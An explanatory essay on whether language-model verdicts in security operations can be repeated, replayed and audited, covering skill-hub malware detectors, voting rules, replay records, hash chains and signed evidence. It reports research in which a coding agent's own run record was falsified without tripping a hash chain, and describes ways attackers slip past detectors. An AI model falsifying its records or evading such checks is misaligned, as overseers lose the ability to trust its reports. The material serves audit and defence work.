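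The experiments don't show how easily this extends to the largest models. The tests across chips used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B repeated its output 1,000 times, but on a single set-up. Qi and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts models and warn that in some of these, requests compete for space in the same parts of the network. Other users' requests could then affect more than the rounding.

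### Models the operator doesn't control

An organisation that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can control all of these causes. It can keep the weights, the compiled software and the standard prompt, and use kernels whose results don't depend on the batch. To rerun decisions after replacing its GPUs, it can keep one of the old machines or use kernels like those in ReproFuse from the start. It also has to stop automatic updates from changing the software. None of this needs new research, but someone has to test the whole set-up at the start and after each change.

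The customer of a hosted model controls the prompt and a few settings, while the provider chooses the kernels, chips and batches. The arithmetic doesn't prevent a provider from offering repeatable output, and a system like LLM-42 would let it charge only the customers who want it. But customers can't make the output repeatable themselves, even by taking a majority vote over several runs.

The provider can also change the model without changing its name. Bassill points out that a request to "gpt-4" in January 2024 ran on a different model from one in October 2023. At the time of his post, a few vendors were starting to offer fixed versions, but he describes their reproducibility as "best-effort rather than bit-identical".

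Even a fixed model version may not give repeatable output, because Chen's two kernels produced different texts with the same weights. A provider could truthfully say that the model hadn't changed while a new kernel or chip changed its output. A SOC that needs exact reruns should ask whether the provider's promise covers the serving software and hardware as well as the weights, and how long the provider will keep that combination available. Two years of support isn't enough if the SOC may have to explain a closed alert six years later.

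When a provider retires a model, customers usually can't rerun it because they have no copy of the weights. Bassill's objection is sound for products that depend on a hosted model without guarantees of repeatable output. A SOC can avoid the problem by using an open-weight model for verdicts it may later have to reproduce and a hosted one for drafts and summaries, where Bassill accepts some variation. It would then have to check whether the open-weight model judges alerts as well as the hosted one.

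## How much security verdicts change between runs, and what fixed rules miss

In security tasks, a model's verdict often changes between runs, which matters more than changes in its wording. Some of the most detailed measurements come from tools that screen skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. Anyone can publish a skill on a public hub, and in February 2026 researchers uncovered a campaign that had distributed hundreds of malicious skills through one hub, ClawHub.

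*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Two detectors use only fixed rules, two rely on a language model, and two can run with rules alone or with a model added.

### Steady scores and changing verdicts

The researchers scored each detector with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked skills that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious skills that the detector blocks. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

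Each of the four detectors that can use a model ran three times with the same skills, settings and model (Qwen3.6). F1 was mostly stable, with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 in 23 of the 28 combinations of detector and dataset. But the share of skills whose verdict changed at least once ranged from 1.2%, for the detector skill-scanner on a synthetic dataset, to 64.3%, for AI-Infra-Guard on MalWild, a set of skills from real hubs.

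These invented verdicts show how an average can stay still while individual cases flip:

| Skill | Truth | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Malicious | Pass | Block | Block |
| B | Malicious | Block | Pass | Block |
| C | Malicious | Block | Block | Pass |
| D | Malicious | Block | Block | Block |
| E | Harmless | Block | Pass | Pass |
| F | Harmless | Pass | Block | Block |

Each run blocks three of the four malicious skills and one of the two harmless ones. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore 0.75 every time, but only skill D always gets the same verdict. The pattern was similar for AI-Infra-Guard on the SkillTrustBench dataset, where 22.1% of verdicts changed but F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.008.

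The 64.3% on MalWild is close to the 63% expected from a detector that blocked each skill at random with a probability of 70%, independently on each of three runs (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³). F1 also varied most on MalWild, with a standard deviation of 0.061. MalWild is unusually hard because all 34 of its benign skills were labeled "malicious" until Yang and colleagues reviewed them by hand and corrected the labels.

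The detectors ran with their default sampling settings, so some of this variation probably comes from random word choice. But the researchers also cite skill-scanner's developers, who reported that verdicts changed on 14% of skills over five runs at temperature zero.

A model's average success rate can stay the same between runs while its individual results change. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find one known vulnerability in each of four WordPress plugins. They used five prompts, so each model made 20 attempts per run, and they did three runs. Qwen 3.5 succeeded in exactly 35% of its attempts in every run, but it gave the same result all three times for only half of the 20 combinations of prompt and plugin.

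Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, at 95%, and found the vulnerability in 48% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 63% but was only 75% consistent. These consistency figures count repeated misses as consistent. For one plugin, no model found the vulnerability, so five of each model's 20 combinations were consistent only because every attempt failed. Excluding those five, Qwen 3.5 was consistent on five of the remaining 15.

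### What fixed rules miss

Fixed rules avoid most of this variation, but they can miss many malicious skills. On a balanced set of 300 synthetic skills, the detector skill-scanner had an F1 of 0.575 with rules alone and 0.902 with Qwen3.6 added. These are calibrated scores, which give malicious and benign skills equal weight. Adding the model raised the number of malicious skills caught from 67 to 142 out of 150.

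Across all seven datasets, adding the model raised skill-scanner's recall from 36.1% to 95.1% and the share of benign skills it blocked from 12.0% to 17.8%. The model could not lower that share, because skill-scanner lets it add findings or make them more serious but never remove a rule's finding.

Yang and colleagues examined why the rule-only detectors let malicious skills through. In 1,120 cases, counting each detector's misses separately, the detector's rules didn't cover the malicious behaviour. One skill, which claimed to report the weather, added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the computer. Skill-scanner had no rule for this, but another detector, skillspector, did. A new rule could therefore close this gap, at least until attackers found another method.

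In another 482 cases, the attack was written in ordinary English. For example, a skill for recovering lost Bitcoin instructed users to download a program and run it, or to copy a script from a web page and paste it into a terminal. The skill contained no command for a rule to match. A rule could look for words such as "download" and "run", but many legitimate installation guides use them too, and an attacker can choose different words. On a dataset whose attacks are written in natural language, skill-scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills with its rules alone and 96.8% with the model added.

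The rules also produced 310 findings that pointed to the right behaviour but were rated too low in severity to block the skill. Raising their severity would risk blocking benign skills too. One of these rules, which flags undeclared network access, matched 48.3% of malicious skills but also 29.3% of benign ones. The difference is often whether the access serves the skill's stated purpose, which a pattern can't easily test.

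Of the two detectors that have no model, ClawHub's own rules never blocked a benign skill but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The other, skillscan-security, is a stricter product that caught 85.1% of malicious skills but also blocked half of the benign ones.

This is the clearest measured trade-off between repeatability and detection in security software. But the researchers ran the rule-only modes just once, so they didn't test whether the rules are repeatable, as their design implies. Results could still vary in practice, because 53 of skillscan-security's scans ended in errors such as timeouts, and the time a scan takes can depend on what else the computer is doing.

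The comparison is also between rules and a model, which differs slightly from comparing repeatable verdicts with varying ones. If the hub served the model so that its output repeated, it would in effect keep one of the three runs and discard the others. F1 was nearly the same in all three runs for most combinations, so this should reduce detection only slightly on average.

Adding a model doesn't always help either. On MalWild, skillspector's rules alone blocked 91 of 95 malicious skills, for an F1 of 0.958. With Qwen3.6 added, it blocked 46 and its F1 fell to 0.634. Skillspector has the model review every finding and discards those the model doesn't confirm, so a mistake by the model can remove a correct finding. With Qwen3.6, verdicts also changed on 57.4% of the skills in that dataset over three runs, so the hub would have caught fewer malicious skills and given less consistent verdicts.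 GPT-5.4 did much better in the same role, with an F1 of 0.931.

Skill-scanner's approach seems safer because its model can only add to what the rules block. Any skill that the rules block stays blocked on every run, and the model's variation affects only the rest. Skill-scanner had the fewest changed verdicts on all seven datasets, but the rules can't fully explain this, because its verdicts were also steady where the rules caught almost nothing. It also sends the model a single prompt for each skill, while the other detectors make several calls, and this may leave fewer chances for its verdicts to change.

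### Where the variation enters

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) separately measured the fixed and learned stages of their tool, which looks for vulnerabilities in source code. Rules drawn from fixes to past vulnerabilities pick out places that might contain a similar flaw. A filter of fixed checks then removes the clearly safe places, and a language model judges the rest.

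The researchers scanned one old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times. Each time, the rules and the filter gave the model, gpt-5-mini, the same list of 8,115 candidates. The model reported between 125 and 147 findings per run. Over the ten runs it reported 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, three runs combined recovered 75.8% of the 243, and five recovered 85.7%.

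In the same experiment, the model gave 93.1% of the candidates the same verdict in all ten runs. That figure is high mainly because the model dismissed most candidates every time. Of the candidates it reported at least once, it reported only 23% in all ten runs.

A SOC's overall repeat rate can mislead it in the same way, since nearly all its alerts are harmless. If 10 of its 10,000 daily alerts come from real attacks, and the model always closes the harmless ones but has a 50% chance of escalating each of the other ten, at least 99.9% of its verdicts will repeat between runs. To learn how stable its triage is, a SOC should therefore measure the repeat rate separately for alerts that any run escalated, or for alerts from staged attacks.

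Wu and colleagues didn't check whether the findings from these ten runs were real vulnerabilities, so a higher count isn't necessarily a better result. Developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, which provided one independent test. Five of the 21 were among the candidates that reached the model. A typical run reported one of these five, and the ten runs together reported four.

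Rerunning the tool could not recover the other 16. The rules missed 14 of them, eight because the tool had no rule for that kind of weakness. The filter removed the remaining two. Most of the loss therefore happened in the repeatable part of the tool.

Fixed rules can also flag too much. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for infinite loops in AI agents, where an agent keeps calling models or tools with no effective limit. The tool's fixed analysis produced the same 340 candidates in each of three runs. GPT-5.5 then discarded those it classified as harmless, leaving 74, 73 and 70 alerts.

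The findings changed more between runs than those similar counts did. Reviewers confirmed 68 real loops among the alerts from the first run, and the later runs caught 64 and 60 of them. The comparison may favour the first run, because its confirmed alerts served as the answer key. Still, an organisation that relied on the last run alone would have missed eight real loops that the same tool had found in the first.

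Without the model, the tool would report all 340 candidates every time: the 68 real loops and 272 false alarms. This repeatability doesn't reduce detection, but reviewers would have to dismiss four false alarms for each real loop. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long each false alarm takes to dismiss. It may be acceptable for a developer who checks a program once before release, but it would be unworkable for a SOC with thousands of alerts a day.

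Switching models changed the results more than rerunning the same model did. With gpt-5.4-mini as the filter, the tool kept 136 alerts but only 41 of the 68 real loops. So when a provider replaces a model, results can change much more than a SOC expects between runs.

### Different steps, same answer

A model can investigate the same case differently from run to run and still reach the same conclusion. In Khatchadourian's data-repair test, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decisions far more often than it repeated the order of its tool calls. Incident analysis, which reconstructs an attack from the traces it left, may often show the same pattern because many of its questions have a definite answer.

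*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 such incidents, with 229 questions in all, and on 135 alerts that might be false. One question asks whether the network traffic contains evidence of port scanning, in which an attacker probes a computer for services to attack, and if so, which address was responsible. A model might count connections per address in one run and filter for failed connections in another, and both runs can identify the same address. The strongest models tested included GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet, both from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

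To judge whether a skill is malicious, the model has to weigh intent as well as facts. Two runs may agree that a skill sends a key to a website but disagree on whether this is theft or an ordinary login. A SOC could reduce this variation by asking the model for facts that ordinary code can check, such as whether a laptop contacted a new domain, and using a written rule to reach the verdict. As with the skill detectors, this works only for attacks whose signs someone can write down.

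### Who benefits from another try

Whether variation between runs is a defect depends partly on whether the attacker or the defender needs only one success. Suppose a hub's detector blocks a malicious skill 70% of the time. An attacker who uploads the skill five times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). The hub can store its verdict and reuse it when the same file is uploaded again, but the attacker can change one character to make the detector run again.

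Random variation in a model's verdicts can help a SOC catch an intrusion. Suppose an intrusion sets off five alerts and the model escalates each with a probability of 40%. If its decisions are independent, it has a 92% chance of escalating at least one (1 − 0.6⁵). A deterministic model that misjudges this kind of alert may well close all five.

The judgements may not be independent, though. Wu and colleagues gave their model small batches of candidates that shared a rule and a source file. Verdicts within a batch tended to flip together, while verdicts in different batches did not. A SOC that shows the model five related alerts at once may therefore get something closer to one judgement than to five. Grouping the alerts also gives the model more context, so the SOC has to choose between a better-informed judgement and several independent ones.

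Variation is also more useful when the results are easy to check. A test can try to trigger each reported vulnerability, so extra runs add leads and the test removes the bad ones. A SOC has no comparable test to confirm that it was right to close an alert. If the system closes the alert on the first verdict, nobody reviews that verdict, even though another run might have produced a different one.

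### Whether voting settles it

Neef and colleagues recommend running a model several times because a single result is hard to trust. The SOC then needs a rule for combining the answers. Suppose the model flags a certain kind of attack in 40% of runs and flags each harmless alert in 5%, independently each time:

| Rule for escalating | Chance of catching the attack | False escalations per 10,000 harmless alerts |
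|---|---|---|
| One run flags it | 40% | 500 |
| Any of three runs flags it | 78% | 1,426 |
| At least two of three flag it | 35% | 73 |
| All three flag it | 6% | 1 |

Majority voting removes most of the false alarms but makes the SOC slightly less likely to catch this attack, because voting makes the model's most frequent verdict more likely. If the model flagged the attack in 60% of runs, a majority vote over three runs would catch it 65% of the time. But if the model misses an attack in most runs, voting makes a miss even more likely.

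In the Pillow scans, a typical run reported one of the five known vulnerabilities that reached the model, so on average the model found each of them about one time in five. The ten runs together found four of the five, but a majority vote would probably have discarded most of those four. Collecting every finding kept all four but produced a longer list to check.

A SOC faces the same choice when it prompts a model in different ways. Tsegai and colleagues compared five approaches to triage on 225 attack alerts and 1,022 benign ones. If a SOC escalated an alert whenever any approach did, it would catch 199 of the attacks (88%) but also escalate 143 of the benign alerts (14%). If it required all five to agree, it would escalate no benign alerts but catch only 32 of the attacks (14%).

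Only two of the 26 shared misses matched a harmless log line exactly, apart from the time and process number, so most could in principle have been caught. The approaches evidently shared weaknesses that more votes of the same kind wouldn't remove. A different source of evidence, such as a fixed rule or a record the model hadn't seen, might remove them.

A SOC may not have to rerun every alert to find the doubtful ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which is about grading written answers, not security, describes a model that estimated the probability that each answer met a criterion, and repeated this five times. Every verdict that changed between runs belonged to a case whose average probability was within 0.1 of one half. If a security model's scores behaved the same way, the SOC could send alerts near the threshold to an analyst and skip the reruns.

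When a model gives no usable score, repeated runs can supply one, but only if their answers can differ. If the SOC makes the model deterministic and runs it five times, an analyst will get five identical answers and won't be able to tell from them how close the decision was.

The cost of repeated runs depends on the model. Yang and colleagues estimate that screening one skill costs about $0.0004 using skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 and $0.55 using AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4. If alerts cost the same, judging 10,000 a day five times each would cost about $20 a day with the first combination and about $27,500 with the second. In the Pillow test, one run cost about $161 with gpt-5-mini and about $900 with GPT-5.5. Ten runs of gpt-5-mini covered at least 97% of what each larger commercial model tested found in a single run.

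A SOC can also run a model several times and still reach a repeatable decision. If it uses repeatable serving software, runs the model with five different recorded seeds and applies a fixed rule to the answers, an auditor can reproduce the final verdict, even though the answers can differ and reveal doubt.

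## What a replay needs and what it proves

An auditor can reproduce a verdict only from a record of everything that influenced it. Suppose the SOC lets a language model on its own server collect the facts about the laptop alert, then applies the points rule to them. At 09:14 the model makes three requests. The organisation's software records show that nobody has run the program before, a registration service lists the domain as registered a week ago, and the threat-intelligence list has no entry for it. The score is again 70, so the system escalates the alert.

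### The contents of a replayable record

To re-execute this decision later, the SOC has to store eight things:

| Item | Content at 09:14 | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The program's fingerprint, the domain, the laptop's name | The model asks different questions |
| Prompts | The model's instructions and its list of tools | The model skips a check |
| Model version | Weights, settings, serving software, type of chip | One changed word leads to a different request |
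| Seed | The starting value for the model's random draws | The model picks different words |
| Tool replies | The three answers, each with its request | The rerun has to stop or ask again |
| Threat intelligence | The list as it stood, without the domain | Today's list brings the score to 110 |
| Time | The date and 09:14 | The domain looks older and earns no points |
| Policy | The points and both thresholds | A later threshold isolates the laptop |

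The auditor needs only the list's original reply if the rerun makes the same request as the original run. With a copy of the whole list, the auditor can also answer a request that the model didn't make at 09:14.

*PACE* (2026), a design for limiting what tool-using agents may do, similarly records the exact code version, a fingerprint of the packaged software, the model's revision, the seed and the policy settings for its experiments. A replay succeeds only if every deterministic field matches.

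The auditor also has to find the right files. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a paper on agents that develop trading strategies, tested 44 run records with a language model as the auditor. When links connected the files and grouped them by stage of work, the model found all the requested evidence and the replay worked for all 44 runs. When the same files were not organised, it found 43.2% of the evidence and the replay worked for none. The test limited the number of lookups, so an investigator who could make more might do better, but a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day can't rely on having time for them.

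### Running the laptop decision again

The auditor starts the recorded software, sets its clock to 09:14 and gives it the stored alert. She can run the model again, which requires the repeatable serving software described earlier. Or she can supply the model's recorded answers, as PACE and ActiveGraph do, and test only the code around the model. PACE calls the model again only in a separate mode and labels the result a non-deterministic replication. If the provider has retired a hosted model, she can only use the recorded answers.

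If the auditor runs the model, its first request checks whether anyone has run the program before. The replay software looks for a stored reply to that exact request. Nakajima's ActiveGraph files each reply under a fingerprint computed from the tool's name and the details sent to it. The model receives the stored reply, makes its second request, and continues until the rule adds up the points. The auditor then compares every request, the score and the decision with the record. If they all match, she has confirmed that the recorded software turns these inputs into an escalation.

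If a storage fault destroyed both the saved reply from the threat-intelligence list and the SOC's copy of the list, the rerun would go normally until the model's third request, when there would be no reply to send back. Today's list can't be used instead because it now includes the domain.

If the auditor filled in "no entry", the result would be 70 points, which matches the record, but the match wouldn't test anything because she would have chosen that answer to produce it. She can conclude only that if the software worked as recorded, the list didn't include the domain, because an entry would have led to isolation.

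For such cases, Zhao (2026) proposes a third verdict in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Besides supported or contradicted, an audit can find a claim undecidable, in which case the auditor names the missing record. In Zhao's invented example, a person must approve any attachment that a firm's agent emails outside the company. The firm lost the approval log for the hour of one such email when it moved its storage. Zhao argues that the auditor should not report a violation, because someone may have approved the email, and should report the lost log separately as a fault in record-keeping. The same approach suits the laptop rerun.

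A reply can also be missing because the model sends a new request. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a data-repair case that Claude Sonnet 5 handled three times. It called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision each time, but it worded one search differently. The first wording found nothing, while the second found a summary of 50 earlier cases. A record of the first run would have held no reply to the second wording. In 570 runs with two models, full paths, including tool inputs and outputs, agreed at rates of only 45–52%.

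ActiveGraph's strict mode stops at such a mismatch, while its permissive mode sends the new request to the live service and adds the answer to the new run's log. The permissive mode helps developers who have edited a prompt, but an auditor should avoid it because it mixes current facts with those from 09:14.

### ReVirt and the replay of whole machines

In 2002, researchers built ReVirt, a system that could replay an intrusion instruction by instruction. The computer under attack was a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, and ReVirt recorded it from outside. An intruder who took over the virtual machine's operating system could delete its ordinary logs but couldn't stop the recording.

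Most processor instructions give the same result whenever they start from the same state, so ReVirt could replay them by running them again. It saved a copy of the disk at the start, then logged only data from outside, such as keystrokes, network messages and clock readings, and the exact timing of interrupts. Interrupts are signals that make a processor switch tasks. ReVirt recorded the timing of each one as the instruction it stopped and the number of branches the program had taken since the previous interrupt.

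Running inside the virtual machine did not noticeably slow ordinary desktop work, but it slowed tasks that relied heavily on the operating system by 13% to 58%. Logging added at most another 8%. A day of one researcher's desktop use produced 0.2 gigabytes of log data.

To test ReVirt, the researchers broke into their own machine through a flaw that could be exploited only when events happened in a particular order. The replay reproduced the break-in and let them trace the damage. They could also pause the replay, inspect files and run new commands, so an investigator could pursue questions that nobody had thought of when the break-in happened.

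This worked because outside data entered through a few simulated devices, and nearly everything inside ran the same way each time. An agent that calls a hosted model has no such boundary. Its operator can record the model's reply, but not the weights, kernels and batch that produced it. Similarly, the SOC can keep a threat-intelligence provider's answer but usually not the provider's whole database, so the auditor can't run a follow-up query on the database as it was at the time.

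The ReVirt paper describes how a computer could avoid storing the messages it receives from another computer. If both computers record themselves, replaying the sender will produce the messages again. The method had not been built when the paper was written, and it requires the two computers to trust each other. To use this method for an agent, the model's provider would have to keep a replayable record of its own servers.

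Running the model locally brings an agent closer to ReVirt's situation, but the order of operations is handled differently. ReVirt excluded machines whose processors share memory, because it would have had to log the order in which they used it. With a GPU, operators use kernels that fix the order of the arithmetic instead of recording it.

### A hash chain in three entries

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the record since the system wrote it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, each log entry stores its number, the previous entry's fingerprint and its own fingerprint. The software computes an entry's fingerprint from its number, its content and the previous fingerprint. Real fingerprints are much longer than the invented ones here:

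| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02, alert from accounts laptop | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14:05, threat list has no entry for domain | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 09:14:06, score 70, escalate | b94a | 2f60 |

If someone changes "no entry" in entry 2 to "one entry", the fingerprint of the new content is 51d3, which doesn't match the stored b94a. If they replace b94a with 51d3, the check fails at entry 3, which still contains b94a. So they also have to update entry 3, which changes its fingerprint from 2f60 to e807. The chain is then consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of 2f60 can tell that it has changed.

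Anyone who controls the log can do this easily. They can also delete entry 3, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens the work of AI agents in genetic design, therefore allows for keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries elsewhere. An auditor who has the fingerprint 2f60 and knows there were three entries will detect both the rewrite and the deletion.

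Determinism provides none of this protection. Rule engines supply one of Solozobov's six kinds of evidence only in part. That kind includes hash chains and sequence numbers, which need separate logging.

The SOC may also be unable to rerun a decision even when the chain is valid. aiAuthZ erases the contents of old entries after a set period but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain still passes its check. The SOC can then prove what it decided but may no longer have the inputs needed to rerun it.

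### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it was false. *AuditWeave* (2026), a log for AI-assisted data work, assumes honest recording, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as something it doesn't attempt.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool that writes its own record of each run, and made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

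Records also lose entries by accident. Another coding tool, SWE-agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the tool rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. SWE-agent rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in the records showed that entries were missing.

Comparing repeated runs doesn't reveal a gap that every record shares. Khatchadourian took 48 runs whose records agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each record, and the records still agreed perfectly. A check for required tools flagged only half of them. A second log, written by the component that ran the tools, exposed all 48 deletions.

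Dai and colleagues also found that a second log helps detect altered records. They recorded the traffic between the agent's software and the model from outside, then checked that log and the agent's own record against each other. In a test whose rules they fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

A SOC often has such logs already. The sensors that raise alerts, the login service and the tool that isolates laptops can each keep their own. If the sensors sent 10,000 alerts and the triage system recorded 9,990 verdicts, the SOC knows that ten verdicts are missing and can look for them. The comparison is much weaker if the same administrator can edit both logs.

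### Signed inputs

Signatures can help establish where an input came from. The sender uses a secret key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring signed evidence before an agent can take a high-risk action. The idea comes from institutions such as medicine, where a doctor can't prescribe certain drugs without a valid licence and other independent checks. The agent declares the action it wants, and a central service gives it a unique identifier and a list of the evidence required. The agent collects each piece from a separate source, which signs its finding together with its name, the identifier and an expiry time. The central service checks all of these and applies a deterministic policy.

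To isolate the laptop, the agent might need a signed statement from the inventory that the laptop is a staff computer and another from the threat-intelligence provider that the domain is on its list. The agent can't forge either statement because it doesn't have the signing keys, and it can't reuse last week's evidence about another laptop because the identifier wouldn't match. If the log keeps the signed statements, even an administrator who rewrites the whole hash chain can't forge the provider's reply. An auditor who reruns the decision must still set the clock back to when it was made, because by evening the evidence will have expired and the central service would refuse the action.

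Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that a signature doesn't make a statement true. If the provider hasn't noticed the malicious domain yet, it will sign an honest but misleading "no entry". An intruder who controls the laptop may be able to make its sensor sign false readings. The facts can also change between the check and the action, though a short expiry time limits this. Collecting several signed statements takes time, so Salfeld-Nebgen doesn't recommend the scheme for high-volume routine work. It seems suitable for isolating a server, but much less so for closing thousands of alerts a day.

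### What a match establishes

Playback shows only what the log contains, while re-execution also shows whether the recorded inputs produce the recorded output. Re-execution therefore reveals tampering if someone changed only the output, but not if they also changed the inputs to match it.

For example, an insider who installed the unknown program on the laptop might hide the escalation by changing the first reply to "program seen before" and the decision to "closed". When the auditor reruns the forged record, the domain earns 30 points, the program earns none, and the system closes the alert, so the replay matches the record. A signature on the first reply or an outside copy of the latest fingerprint would reveal the forgery.

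A match also covers only what the auditor recomputed, which in He and Yu's test was the gate and not the model. If the threat-intelligence list had a wrong entry at 09:14, a full rerun will use the same entry.

Neither kind of replay can show that a model's stated reasons were its real ones. Playback shows that an explanation is in the log, but the model may not have written it. When Dai and colleagues asked a model what had happened in the 14 runs with an invented sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. Re-execution can show that the model produces this explanation from these inputs, but a model can do so every time without having reached its verdict that way.

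Re-execution makes it easier to test a stated reason. If the model itself gives the verdict, and its stated reason for escalating is that the domain was new, the auditor can change the registration date in the stored reply to a year ago and run the model again. ActiveGraph lets her branch the run at that point and reuse the stored answers for everything before it. If a repeatable model still escalates, the verdict didn't depend on the domain being new. If the verdict changes, the domain's age mattered, but the model may also have relied on something missing from its explanation. With a model that varies between runs, she would need to run each version many times to tell whether the new date affected the verdict.

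### A requirement still awaiting its full test

*Insuring Every Action*, the framework for estimating the risk of agents' actions, depends on replay for its experiments. It collects a model's proposals once, then runs them through the same software with different risk budgets. If the software is deterministic, any difference in the results must come from the budgets. The paper therefore requires the output to match byte for byte and calls determinism "the binding constraint".

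It identifies six places where variation could enter, including the code that interprets proposals, the clock and the random simulations. It also requires the software to record the system's state in a fixed form before computing a fingerprint, by sorting every table, converting times to one format and rounding decimals to six places. Rounding removes most small differences, but 0.12345649 and 0.12345651 round to 0.123456 and 0.123457 and so give different fingerprints.

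The software has tests for individual parts, such as the state fingerprint. When the paper appeared in May 2026, a test that whole replays match bit for bit was still planned for the next version. Parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined, for instance if one sends a list to the next in an order that varies.

By the paper's own standard, a failure at any of the six points would undermine its comparisons even if the numbers looked the same. Its results therefore depend on a property that the existing tests support but don't establish. The paper also warns that if the risk estimates were bad, a deterministic system's behaviour would be "reproducible but unsafe".

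### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The article also doesn't require identical output, so a system that samples its verdicts at random can comply if it keeps adequate logs.

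The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education. It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law covers.

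Whether a security tool counts as high-risk depends on its use. Ordinary alert triage isn't among the fields Cuatrecasas mentions. The Act also covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, but recital 55 of the 2024 text excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. A tool that watches employees for signs of data theft is harder to classify, because employment is one of the listed fields and a manager might use the results to discipline someone. Many SOC products therefore probably fall outside Article 12, but it could apply if a customer uses one to judge staff.

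Technical standards may eventually specify in more detail what to log. In September 2026, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao also examines a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. The draft has no legal force, but it calls for tamper-evident records from which someone could reconstruct what an agent did and who authorised it. Reconstruction from records doesn't require the agent to give the same output twice, so a vendor who presents determinism as a legal requirement under Article 12 is overstating the law.

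## Whether a repeatable decision is a correct or a secure one

A system can pass every replay test and still be wrong each time, as Gemma 3 27B was on the attack logs in the baseline test by Eilertsen and colleagues, which left out the investigation. When the researchers let the same model search the logs first, its verdicts became less consistent and more accurate:

| Model and set-up | Verdicts on attack logs | Verdicts on quiet logs |
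|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no investigation | 100% benign | 100% benign |
| Gemma, with investigation | 81% malicious, 15% uncertain, 4% benign | 52% benign, 48% uncertain |
| GPT-5-mini, no investigation | 100% uncertain | 100% uncertain |
| GPT-5-mini, with investigation | 100% malicious | 100% uncertain |

With investigation, two runs of Gemma on the attack logs would agree only about 68% of the time (0.81² + 0.15² + 0.04²). A buyer who chose the more repeatable set-up would therefore pick the one without investigation, which never caught the attack.

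GPT-5-mini was perfectly consistent across repeated runs both with and without the investigation, but it could tell the attack from the quiet period only with the investigation. Even then, an analyst would have had to review every harmless alert.

A better test is whether the verdict changes when the evidence does. Gemma's baseline verdict stayed the same, even when the researchers varied the input further, so it carried no information about the alert.

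The paper's text says that all four models called the attack benign in the baseline, but its table shows that only Gemma did so in every run. The other three answered "uncertain" in 65% to 100% of runs. The difference matters because an alert labelled uncertain can go to an analyst, while one labelled benign is dismissed. The test used one attack and an invented alert, so its percentages are weak evidence of error rates in a working SOC.

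### When a small change reverses the verdict

Under the points rule, the system escalates the laptop alert if the domain is 29 days old and closes it if the domain is 30 days old. Any rule that turns a range of scores into a few verdicts has thresholds where a tiny difference in the input changes the verdict. An attacker who knows the rule can register domains 30 days before using them.

Learned models have thresholds too, but these depend on many measurements at once and nobody wrote them down. A simple classifier might make 1,000 measurements of a file, multiply each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and block the file if the total is above zero. If a malicious file scores 0.5, an attacker can shift every measurement by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift lowers the total by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1, so the file scores −0.5 and gets through. Real attackers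 have less freedom because the malicious program still has to work, but they have many measurements to choose from.

An extra word in a language model's input slightly changes the numbers it uses to choose every later token, which can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Batch-invariant kernels prevent other users' requests from having this effect, but they don't remove the near-ties. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) lists sensitivity to the order of answers as a known limitation of using one model to judge another's output. A triage model might also change its verdict when it reads the same log entries in a different order.

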